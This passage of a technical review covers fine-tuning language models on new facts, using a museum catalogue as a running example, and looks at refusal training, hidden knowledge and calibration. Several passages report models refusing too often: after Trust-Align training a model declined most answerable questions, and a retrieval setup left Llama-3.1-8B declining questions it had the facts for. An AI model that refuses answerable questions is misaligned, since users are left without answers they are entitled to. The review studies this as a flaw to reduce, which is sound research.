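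R-Tuning models refused between 87% and 99% of the unanswerable questions in three test sets, while models given ordinary fine-tuning refused between 1% and 35%. These sets contain only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Average precision, which measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, provides stronger evidence. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on one question set at a time, R-Tuning scored higher on this measure in 10 of 12 comparisons, though three of those gains were under half a point.

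Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more willing to refuse. In the same experiments, it raised refusals on all three sets for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but lowered them for the 13-billion-parameter one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama 2 13B, which was further trained as an assistant, had a refusal gap of 17.5 points, while the base model had almost none. Whether a model still abstains after fine-tuning depends partly on the training data and on how it behaved beforehand.

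Models trained to abstain can also decline too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested several of them on questions with retrieved documents. A method called Trust-Align raised the share of unanswerable questions that a 7-billion-parameter model declined from 57.0% to 89.7%. But the model then attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones, and its answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. The training made the model decline more often without making it better at choosing which questions to decline. Its refusal gap, the difference between the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions it declined, was about 32 points, compared with at least 36 for the original model, which attempted at least 78.7% of answerable questions.

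*Abstain-R1* (2026) had a milder result. It first fine-tunes a model on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, to avoid biasing it either way, and then uses reinforcement learning. In *DeclineCraft*'s tests, the resulting model was 44.9% accurate, compared with 49.1% for the model it started from.

### Facts a model holds but cannot produce

Relabelling depends on identifying what a model does not know, and sampling its answers can get this wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model holds internally but does not express. For each question they collected about 1,000 of the model's answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and scored every answer in different ways. The model's knowledge according to a scoring method is

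$$K = \frac{\text{number of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{number of right-wrong pairs}}.$$

If the right answer outscores three of four wrong ones, $K$ is 0.75. External scores use the probability the model gives to an answer, or to the statement that the answer is true. The internal score comes from a probe on the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge when the internal score gives a higher $K$ than any external score.

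Across about 1,700 questions and three models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by an average of 40% in relative terms, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

SliCK, the sorting method behind the relabelling experiment, draws 170 answers, so it would probably label a fact Unknown if the model's activations contain it but its answers don't. Relabelling would then train the model to say it does not know that fact. This is harmless to a user who could never have got the answer, but it might weaken the link between the model's internal signals and what it says. The probe may somewhat overstate the problem, because it learned from questions of the same four types as the test questions and could favour answers that merely look plausible,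 such as a Norwegian name for a Norwegian writer's husband.

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) bases its refusal training examples on the model's internal beliefs rather than on whether its answers are correct. The aim is to reduce both unnecessary refusals and confident errors.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering let models recall many facts that they had stored but could not produce otherwise, so a model that refuses without reasoning may be refusing a question it could answer. However, the study usually counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, including two in the reverse direction. Some of the recall failures are therefore cases of the reversal problem, and the model would still answer the direct question correctly. Failures were most common for obscure facts. The best models had stored nearly as many of these as popular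 facts, but their recall of the obscure ones was often more than 25 points lower.

A fine-tuned model may say "I don't know" for several reasons. It may have lost the fact, it may still store the fact but be unable to retrieve it, or it may have become too cautious to state it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looks for the second case by giving the model only the first token of the correct answer and checking whether it can complete the rest. As a control, it also tries wrong first tokens to which the model assigned equal probability. Running this test before and after fine-tuning would help separate facts that a model has lost from facts it can no longer retrieve.

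### Learning some facts while declining others

The museum wants a model that states what is in the catalogue and still declines questions about paintings it knows nothing about. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, try to train both behaviours together. They invented a consistent set of future events, such as elections and typhoons between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could have met the facts before. Their method, SYNAPSE, has two stages. It trains a model on generated news articles about the events, then on pairs of better and worse responses:

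- For a question about a new fact, the better response reasons its way to the correct answer. The worse one gives outdated information, makes something up or declines to answer.
- For a question about something the model has no basis to know, the better response declines and the worse one invents an answer. Some of these questions concern unknown people or places, and others ask for very specific details about known ones.

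The second group would correspond to paintings outside the catalogue and questions such as how much the frame of *The Amber Ferry* weighs. Penalising unnecessary refusals matters because a model that refuses too readily can fail to use new facts. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the new facts through several retrieval methods instead, it declined to answer 72.53% of the questions even when the relevant facts were present. SYNAPSE improved accuracy on questions about the invented events by about 14 points over earlier methods.

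The second stage uses direct preference optimization, which measures each change in the model's preferences against a frozen copy of the model. This somewhat restrains the outputs, but the training pairs determine which refusals the model should keep. Without such pairs, a simple penalty for departing from the frozen copy can preserve only the refusals that the copy already gives.

Studies of other behaviours suggest that general constraints on fine-tuning cannot be relied on to preserve a model's ability to say that it does not know. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured how well models followed instructions, solved maths problems and wrote code after learning new knowledge. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, LoRA cut the loss in instruction following from 14.87 points to 4.80, but it also lowered the score on the new knowledge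 from 40.9 to 35.6. A KL penalty on the outputs prevented forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model on one dataset, but not in three larger models. Models also learn to decline to answer mostly after pre-training, so this behaviour may be just as vulnerable. It did weaken under LoRA in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

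## What constraints do to confidence

Confidence comes in degrees, so a model could keep refusing the right questions while its confidence in the answers it does give stops matching its accuracy. Early evidence suggested that methods that limit forgetting would also prevent this mismatch, but later studies have found that a method can preserve much of a model's old ability and still leave it badly calibrated.

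### Preserving what pre-training learned

*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) offers hopeful evidence from RoBERTa, an older language model trained to fill in hidden words. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa was well calibrated at that task. Its expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was between 2.7 and 7.5 points on seven collections of text when 15% of the tokens were hidden, and at most about 10 points when half were hidden.

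The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Its confidence rose throughout training, most of all on text unrelated to the task. After three passes through the data, the model was nearly 100% confident in its judgements of Wikipedia passages, for which the task makes no sense. The researchers proposed that fine-tuning had distorted the features that let the model be uncertain about unfamiliar text, and that preserving those features would preserve calibration.

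They tested this with several constraints on three classification tasks. The table gives ECE, in points, on data from a different source than the training data.

| Method | Logical inference | Paraphrases | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.1 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| LoRA | 1.7 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| L2 penalty towards pre-trained weights | 0.9 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Mixout | 1.1 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
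| Continued word-filling, matched to a frozen copy | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 |

Mixout randomly resets some weights to their pre-trained values at each training step. The method in the last row keeps training the model to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text, and penalises it for departing from the frozen copy's probabilities. This method had by far the lowest error on paraphrases, where the weight constraints helped less. Kaplan and colleagues later found that output penalties had a similar advantage in protecting facts.

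Some of the improvement came with reduced learning. LoRA's accuracy on familiar data was 2 to 4 points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, while the frozen-copy method lost less than 1 point. LoRA also worsened calibration on familiar data in the task about everyday situations, raising ECE from 1.4 to 5.1 points. He and colleagues note that the weight penalties had to be fairly strong to improve calibration, which sometimes lowered accuracy considerably. Their tasks involved choosing among a few labels, so the results don't show what happens when a model learns new facts.

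### Assistants start out overconfident

Preserving a model's confidence is useful only if that confidence was good to begin with. RoBERTa had only been pre-trained. Most models that people fine-tune today have also been post-trained, which turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points. For Qwen3-4B, ECE rose from 0.04 in the base model to 0.24 in the assistant.

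The researchers also showed each model a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some prompts presented the answer as the model's own reply, and others as part of the user's message. The models were 16 to 27 points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without any training. Because the format affects confidence, a study comparing confidence before and after fine-tuning has to use the same prompt format both times.

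The higher ECE of assistants points to a risk in constrained fine-tuning. If a museum limits how much fine-tuning changes an assistant, it may preserve the assistant's overconfidence along with its knowledge of art. This could happen even if the hypothesis about pre-trained features is entirely correct, because post-training had already changed those features.

### Known facts and rising confidence

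The data also affects confidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, used SliCK to sort the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, by whether Llama-3-8B could already answer them. They kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions and built six training sets of equal size. The share of HighlyKnown questions rose from 0% in the first set to 100% in the sixth, in steps of 20 percentage points.

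Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, both on OpenBookQA and on two other question sets that the model had not trained on. The same pattern appeared in three other models, with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, and on medical questions that required a written answer.

When the model trained on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but its confidence kept rising. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on known questions averaged more than 85% confidence even on its wrong answers. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. Training on unknown questions therefore improved the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the average level of confidence.

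One simple explanation is the training loss. If a model chooses between two answers and gives its preferred one a probability of 80%, doubling the gap between their scores raises that to 94%. This lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 if the preferred answer is right, but raises it from 1.61 to 2.83 if it is wrong. In a training set of known facts, the preferred answer is nearly always right, so training can keep reducing the loss by making the model more certain about everything. The same certainty raises the loss on unknown facts, at least until the model has learned them.

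The "Unknown" label also means something different in a multiple-choice test. A model guessing among four options would be right about a quarter of the time, so it would almost never get every sampled answer wrong. Most Unknown questions must therefore be ones where the model consistently prefers a wrong option. They are closer to misconceptions than to missing facts, and training on them penalises the model's firm preferences. This can't be the whole explanation, since the pattern also appeared with written answers.

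### Restraining confidence only on known facts

Removing known questions from the training data does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one question set and got worse on another. Their alternative, CogCalib, keeps all the data but treats known and unknown examples differently.

1. Train normally for a short time, so that the model learns the answer format.
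2. Test the model on a separate set of questions with known answers. Find the loss value that best separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, and update this threshold regularly during training.
3. Count a training example as known if its loss is at or below the threshold.
4. Add a term to the loss that discourages high confidence, but only for known examples.

The combined loss is

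$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, $I$ is 1 for known examples and 0 for others, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. One choice for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right answer to the alternatives.

With label smoothing, CogCalib reduced Llama-3-8B's average ECE on five multiple-choice tests from 14.5 points to 4.5, and average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.4%. The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, the model's ECE on psychology questions was 14.8 points with CogCalib, compared with 23.4 with ordinary fine-tuning.

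Applying the calibration term to unknown examples as well lowered accuracy on other tests. This is a reason to be careful about using label smoothing on new facts as a lower-compute substitute for Kaplan and colleagues' frozen copy.

### Why unknown facts can harm accuracy and help confidence

Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts damages a model, while Wang and colleagues found that it improves one. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. In Gekhman's experiment, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell to 55.8% after prolonged training on unknown facts. A model with 56% confidence in each of those answers would be almost perfectly calibrated on them, despite having lost a lot of knowledge.

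The tasks also differed. Learning the answer to one science question can help with another, because both may depend on the same principle, but learning that Benedict is in Hubbard County doesn't help a model place any other town. Wang and colleagues tested accuracy on the task being trained and on two other question sets, but didn't report accuracy separately for questions the model could answer beforehand. Their results therefore don't show how much the model forgot in the sense Gekhman and colleagues measured.

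Training length probably matters too. Gekhman and colleagues found that most of the damage occurred after the model had fitted the unknown facts. By then, the model's preferred answer to every training question is correct, so the unknown facts no longer penalise overconfidence. A model trained long enough on new facts could end up both less accurate and more confident.

This creates a problem for developers who filter their training data. Removing unknown facts is one of the best ways to preserve a model's accuracy on facts it already knew, but it leaves only known facts, the kind that made Wang and colleagues' models most overconfident. Measuring the confidence of Gekhman and colleagues' filtered models would show how serious the problem is. Until then, developers who filter should check calibration separately, and could add a CogCalib-style term to the remaining facts.

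### Slowing down when the loss is high

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures learning, forgetting and confidence in the same models. It also introduces FINCH, a constraint that limits the size of training steps according to the current loss.

FINCH is based on a limit on how much a model can forget in one step. Let $\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ be the rise in the loss on old data, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}_B$ the loss on the current batch of training examples. Then

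$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_B} + C_2\,\eta^2\mathcal{L}_B,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. The proof has three main steps.

1. If the network is reasonably smooth, a small change in its weights can change the log-probability of an old answer only by an amount proportional to the size of the change, plus a small correction.
2. In plain gradient descent, the size of the weight change is the learning rate times the size of the gradient.
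3. The gradient is large only if the model's probabilities are far from the training answers. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance to a multiple of the square root of the loss.

For small steps the first term dominates, so the limit stays constant if the learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss. FINCH therefore sets

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal{L}} + \varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right),$$

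where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is a running average of the loss, $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\max}$ is a cap. Leaving aside the cap, the learning rate at a loss of 4 is a quarter of the rate at a loss of 0.25. The usual schedule does roughly the opposite. It reaches its highest rate early in training, when the loss on new facts is still high, and then declines.

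The simplified memory used earlier to explain interference gives some support for this. In it, an update shifts old facts in proportion to the gap between the right answer and the model's prediction. That gap is 0.99 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1%, and 0.10 when it gives 90%. FINCH changes the learning rate by a factor of 6.6 between these two cases, which cancels most of the difference.

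But the bound is only an upper limit, and it is the same whether or not the new names resemble old ones. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. The theory is therefore a reason to try the schedule, but evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

### Learning, forgetting and confidence in the same models

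Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. They tested the new facts with 400 reworded multiple-choice questions and measured forgetting on four general benchmarks covering common sense, academic knowledge and instruction following.

Three other measures are closer to honesty. TruthfulQA contains questions with tempting but false answers. In HaluEval, the model sees a correct response and a hallucinated one and has to identify the hallucinated one. The third measure is calibration. The researchers asked the model how confident it was in its TruthfulQA answers and calculated the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome.

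The table gives accuracy on the new facts in percent and changes from the original model in points. One point on the Brier score is 0.01, and a lower score is better.

| Method | New facts | General benchmarks | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| L2 penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 | −12.0 | −1.2 | +13.6 |
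| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | −15.7 | −19.9 | −7.8 | +17.5 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | −8.0 | −11.7 | −8.2 | +12.8 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | −5.4 | +5.1 | +12.7 |
| DFT | 55.8 | −1.1 | −4.9 | +2.7 | +6.7 |
| Token masking (STM) | 53.8 | +0.6 | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

WiSE-FT averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. FLOW gives less weight to training examples with a high loss, and TALR and DFT do the same for individual tokens. STM ignores high-loss tokens.

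Token masking has the best scores for preserving the original model, but it taught the model almost nothing. Accuracy on the new facts was 53.5% before training and 53.8% after. This is expected, since token masking ignores the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and those tokens contain the new facts. DFT is nearly as clear an example of a method that preserves the model by preventing it from learning.

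FINCH learned as much as ordinary fine-tuning with no average loss on the general benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate lost only 1.5 points on the benchmarks, but reached just 65.8% on the new facts. In Llama-3-8B, FINCH reached 84.3% on the new facts and lost 1.2 points on the benchmarks, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.3% and lost 9.0 points.

Not all of the benchmark losses reflect lost knowledge. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B's average reply on the instruction-following test shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, which probably made some of the instructions harder to meet. The new-fact questions are reworded, so they test more than memorised wording, but they are also multiple choice, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

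The L2 penalty and LoRA reduced the loss on general benchmarks but barely affected calibration. The Brier score rose by 13.6 points with the L2 penalty and 14.9 with LoRA, compared with 14.7 under ordinary fine-tuning. This counts against the hypothesis that preserving pre-trained features preserves calibration. The results on two other tasks, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician, gave it no more support.

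| Method | Invented authors | Chemistry | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +14.7 | +1.4 | +6.2 |
| L2 penalty | +13.6 | +6.7 | +5.7 |
| LoRA | +14.9 | +5.2 | +12.7 |
| FINCH | +9.1 | +2.6 | +3.3 |

On chemistry, all three constraints increased the Brier score more than ordinary fine-tuning did. This conflicts with He and colleagues' results, but several differences between the studies could explain why. He and colleagues measured the probabilities a classifier gave its labels, and adjusted the strength of their weight penalties for each task. Prashant and colleagues measured the confidence an assistant stated in words, and used one fixed strength for the L2 penalty. Their model had also been post-trained, so its confidence may already have been poorly calibrated before fine-tuning.

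### Separating lost accuracy from lost calibration

A Brier score gets worse when a model makes more mistakes, even if its confidence doesn't change. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. When an answer changes from right to wrong, its squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.81, so each percentage point of lost accuracy adds 0.8 points to the Brier score on a 100-point scale. Applying this to the accuracy losses on TruthfulQA gives a rough idea of how much of each rise in Brier score comes from mistakes alone.

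| Method | Rise in Brier score | Expected from lost accuracy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.7 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| L2 penalty | 13.6 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| LoRA | 14.9 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| FINCH | 9.1 | 2.1 | 7.0 |

On this estimate, FINCH's advantage in the Brier score comes entirely from keeping more answers right. The part of the score that lost accuracy does not explain is larger for FINCH than for the other three methods. FINCH's model may have kept its knowledge while its stated confidence became less reliable, which an accuracy test would not detect.

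The estimate depends on the assumed 90% confidence, though FINCH still has the largest remainder at 100%. A more serious weakness is that the accuracy and confidence tests used different prompts, so accuracy may not have fallen by the same amount in both. Reporting ECE and AUROC from the confidence test would settle this. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that FINCH does not fully preserve calibration.

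### Lists of answers that should contain the right one

Some systems use a model's confidence to produce a short list of possible answers. Conformal prediction chooses the length of each list so that a target share of the lists, such as 90%, contain the right answer. The share of lists that contain the right answer is called coverage.

Suppose a museum wants lists of possible painters with 90% coverage.

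1. It takes 99 paintings whose painters it knows, and records the probability that the model gives to the right painter of each.
2. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. Say this is 0.08.
3. For a new painting, it lists every painter to whom the model gives a probability of at least 0.08.

If the model gives Vermeer a probability of 0.70, de Hooch 0.20, Steen 0.07 and Hals 0.03, the list contains Vermeer and de Hooch. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model more certain, so that Vermeer gets 0.93 and de Hooch 0.05. The old threshold then leaves only Vermeer on the list. If the painter was de Hooch, the model's top answer is wrong both before and after fine-tuning, so its accuracy is the same, but the list no longer contains the right answer.

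*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) measured this effect by fine-tuning five models on sequences of tasks, mostly classification and multiple-choice questions. On average, coverage of the tasks fell by 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 92% to 61% while its accuracy fell by only 3 points.

The researchers then tested ten methods for preventing forgetting on Llama-3 8B, each combined with LoRA. The table gives the losses, in points, for ordinary fine-tuning and five of these methods.

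| Method | Accuracy lost | Coverage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on each task in turn | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| PackNet, which reserves weights for each task | 3.5 | 30.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks separate | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Replay of 5% of the old data | 1.7 | 22.8 |

All ten methods cut the accuracy loss to between 1.7 and 4.6 points, but coverage still fell by 23 to 30 points. Learning without Forgetting penalises changes in the model's outputs, but it compares them only on the new task's examples, which may explain why it did not keep the probabilities stable.

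Some of the most striking results come from models that could not do the task to begin with. Pythia-1.4B's coverage on a logical inference task fell from 87% to 34% after training on an unrelated task, while its accuracy barely changed. But its accuracy started at 30%, about what guessing would achieve with three possible answers. On two tasks with two possible answers, it started at 39% and 49%. Stable accuracy means little when a model starts at chance, because it has almost no skill to lose. After later tasks, coverage on the inference task rose to 100%, so the old threshold can also produce lists that are too long.

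### Recalibrating after fine-tuning

These coverage losses all depend on keeping the old threshold. Shihab and colleagues also tried updating it, using examples held out from training. The results are for Llama-3 8B on the same sequence of tasks.

| Recalibration after each task | Coverage lost, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| One threshold, set on the latest task | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
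| One threshold, set on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A separate threshold for each task, from 200 examples | 1.8 |
| A separate threshold for each task, from 1,000 new examples | 1.1 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by a single number, chosen to make its confidence fit the held-out examples. Setting a new threshold for each task worked much better than temperature scaling and nearly eliminated the loss of coverage with only 200 examples per task. The model's scores had shifted, but they could still be used to build lists with the intended coverage. Changing the threshold doesn't change the model, so its accuracy stays the same. One table in the study shows a smaller accuracy loss with this method, but that must be a mistake, and the study's text and another table give accuracy as unchanged.

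The recovery follows from the mathematics, so it isn't evidence that the model is good. If the held-out examples and the new question come from the same source, the new question is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the right answer will clear the threshold about 90% of the time. A model that knew nothing about art could achieve 90% coverage by listing nearly every painter. The average length of the lists before and after fine-tuning would show how much useful information the scores still contain.

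A single threshold does worse because it guarantees the right coverage only on average. A museum could have 90% coverage overall, with 98% for famous paintings and 82% for its catalogue. Separate thresholds would avoid this, but the museum would need labelled examples from both groups and a way to tell which group a question belongs to. Neither approach helps when the painter is not among the possible answers. The guarantee also applies only to questions with a fixed set of answers, and Shihab and colleagues describe their tests on open-ended writing as exploratory.

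*Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) is a precedent for keeping old examples for recalibration. In its experiments, mainly on image recognition, methods for preventing forgetting did not produce calibrated models by themselves. Mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into the recalibration data improved calibration.

Recalibrating on the wrong questions can make calibration worse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions call for written answers, and used that dataset to choose a temperature. Applying the same temperature to OpenBookQA raised ECE from 12.7 to 40.7 points. The two kinds of question also required different ways of calculating confidence, which probably made the mismatch worse. A museum that recalibrated its model only on the catalogue could likewise make the model's confidence about everything else less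 reliable.

### Training confidence while holding answers in place

A developer can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately, and use a constraint to stop that training from making its answers worse. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Just how sure are you?* with two models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images.

For each training question, the researchers sampled ten answers from the original model and recorded the share that were right. They trained the model to state that share as its confidence. One term in the loss pulled confidence towards 50% to stop it collapsing to the extremes. Another trained the model to lower its confidence when the researchers removed useful evidence, for example by replacing the image with a black one. A KL penalty kept the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy.

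The KL penalty discouraged the model from departing from a frozen copy in its reasoning and answer, but not in its confidence score. The frozen copy was badly overconfident, so matching its confidence would have preserved the fault the researchers wanted to remove.

The table gives results for MedGemma-4B, a medical model. It trained only on questions from the first set.

| Test set | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
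|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

On the two unfamiliar sets, calibration error fell sharply and accuracy hardly changed. Without the KL penalty, accuracy fell by 15.0 points on PMC-VQA and 11.3 on MedXpertQA. The constraint was therefore needed to preserve the model's answers, and the other parts of the loss improved its calibration.

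The ECE figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. When an overconfident model is right about half of the time, as on PMC-VQA, moving its confidence towards 50% reduces ECE even if the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC is a better guide, and it improved only moderately on PMC-VQA. On MedXpertQA it stayed close to 0.5, so the model became less confident, but its confidence was still little help in finding its mistakes.

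Senoglu and colleagues did not teach the model new facts, and doing so during confidence training could make their confidence targets inaccurate. The targets come from the original model's answers and stay accurate only if those answers stay much the same, which the KL penalty helps to ensure. A museum's model is supposed to change its answers about the catalogue, so targets set before training would go out of date, as R-Tuning's labels do. The museum would have to teach the model the catalogue first, sample its answers again, and only then train its confidence, using a copy of the updated model as the reference for the KL penalty.
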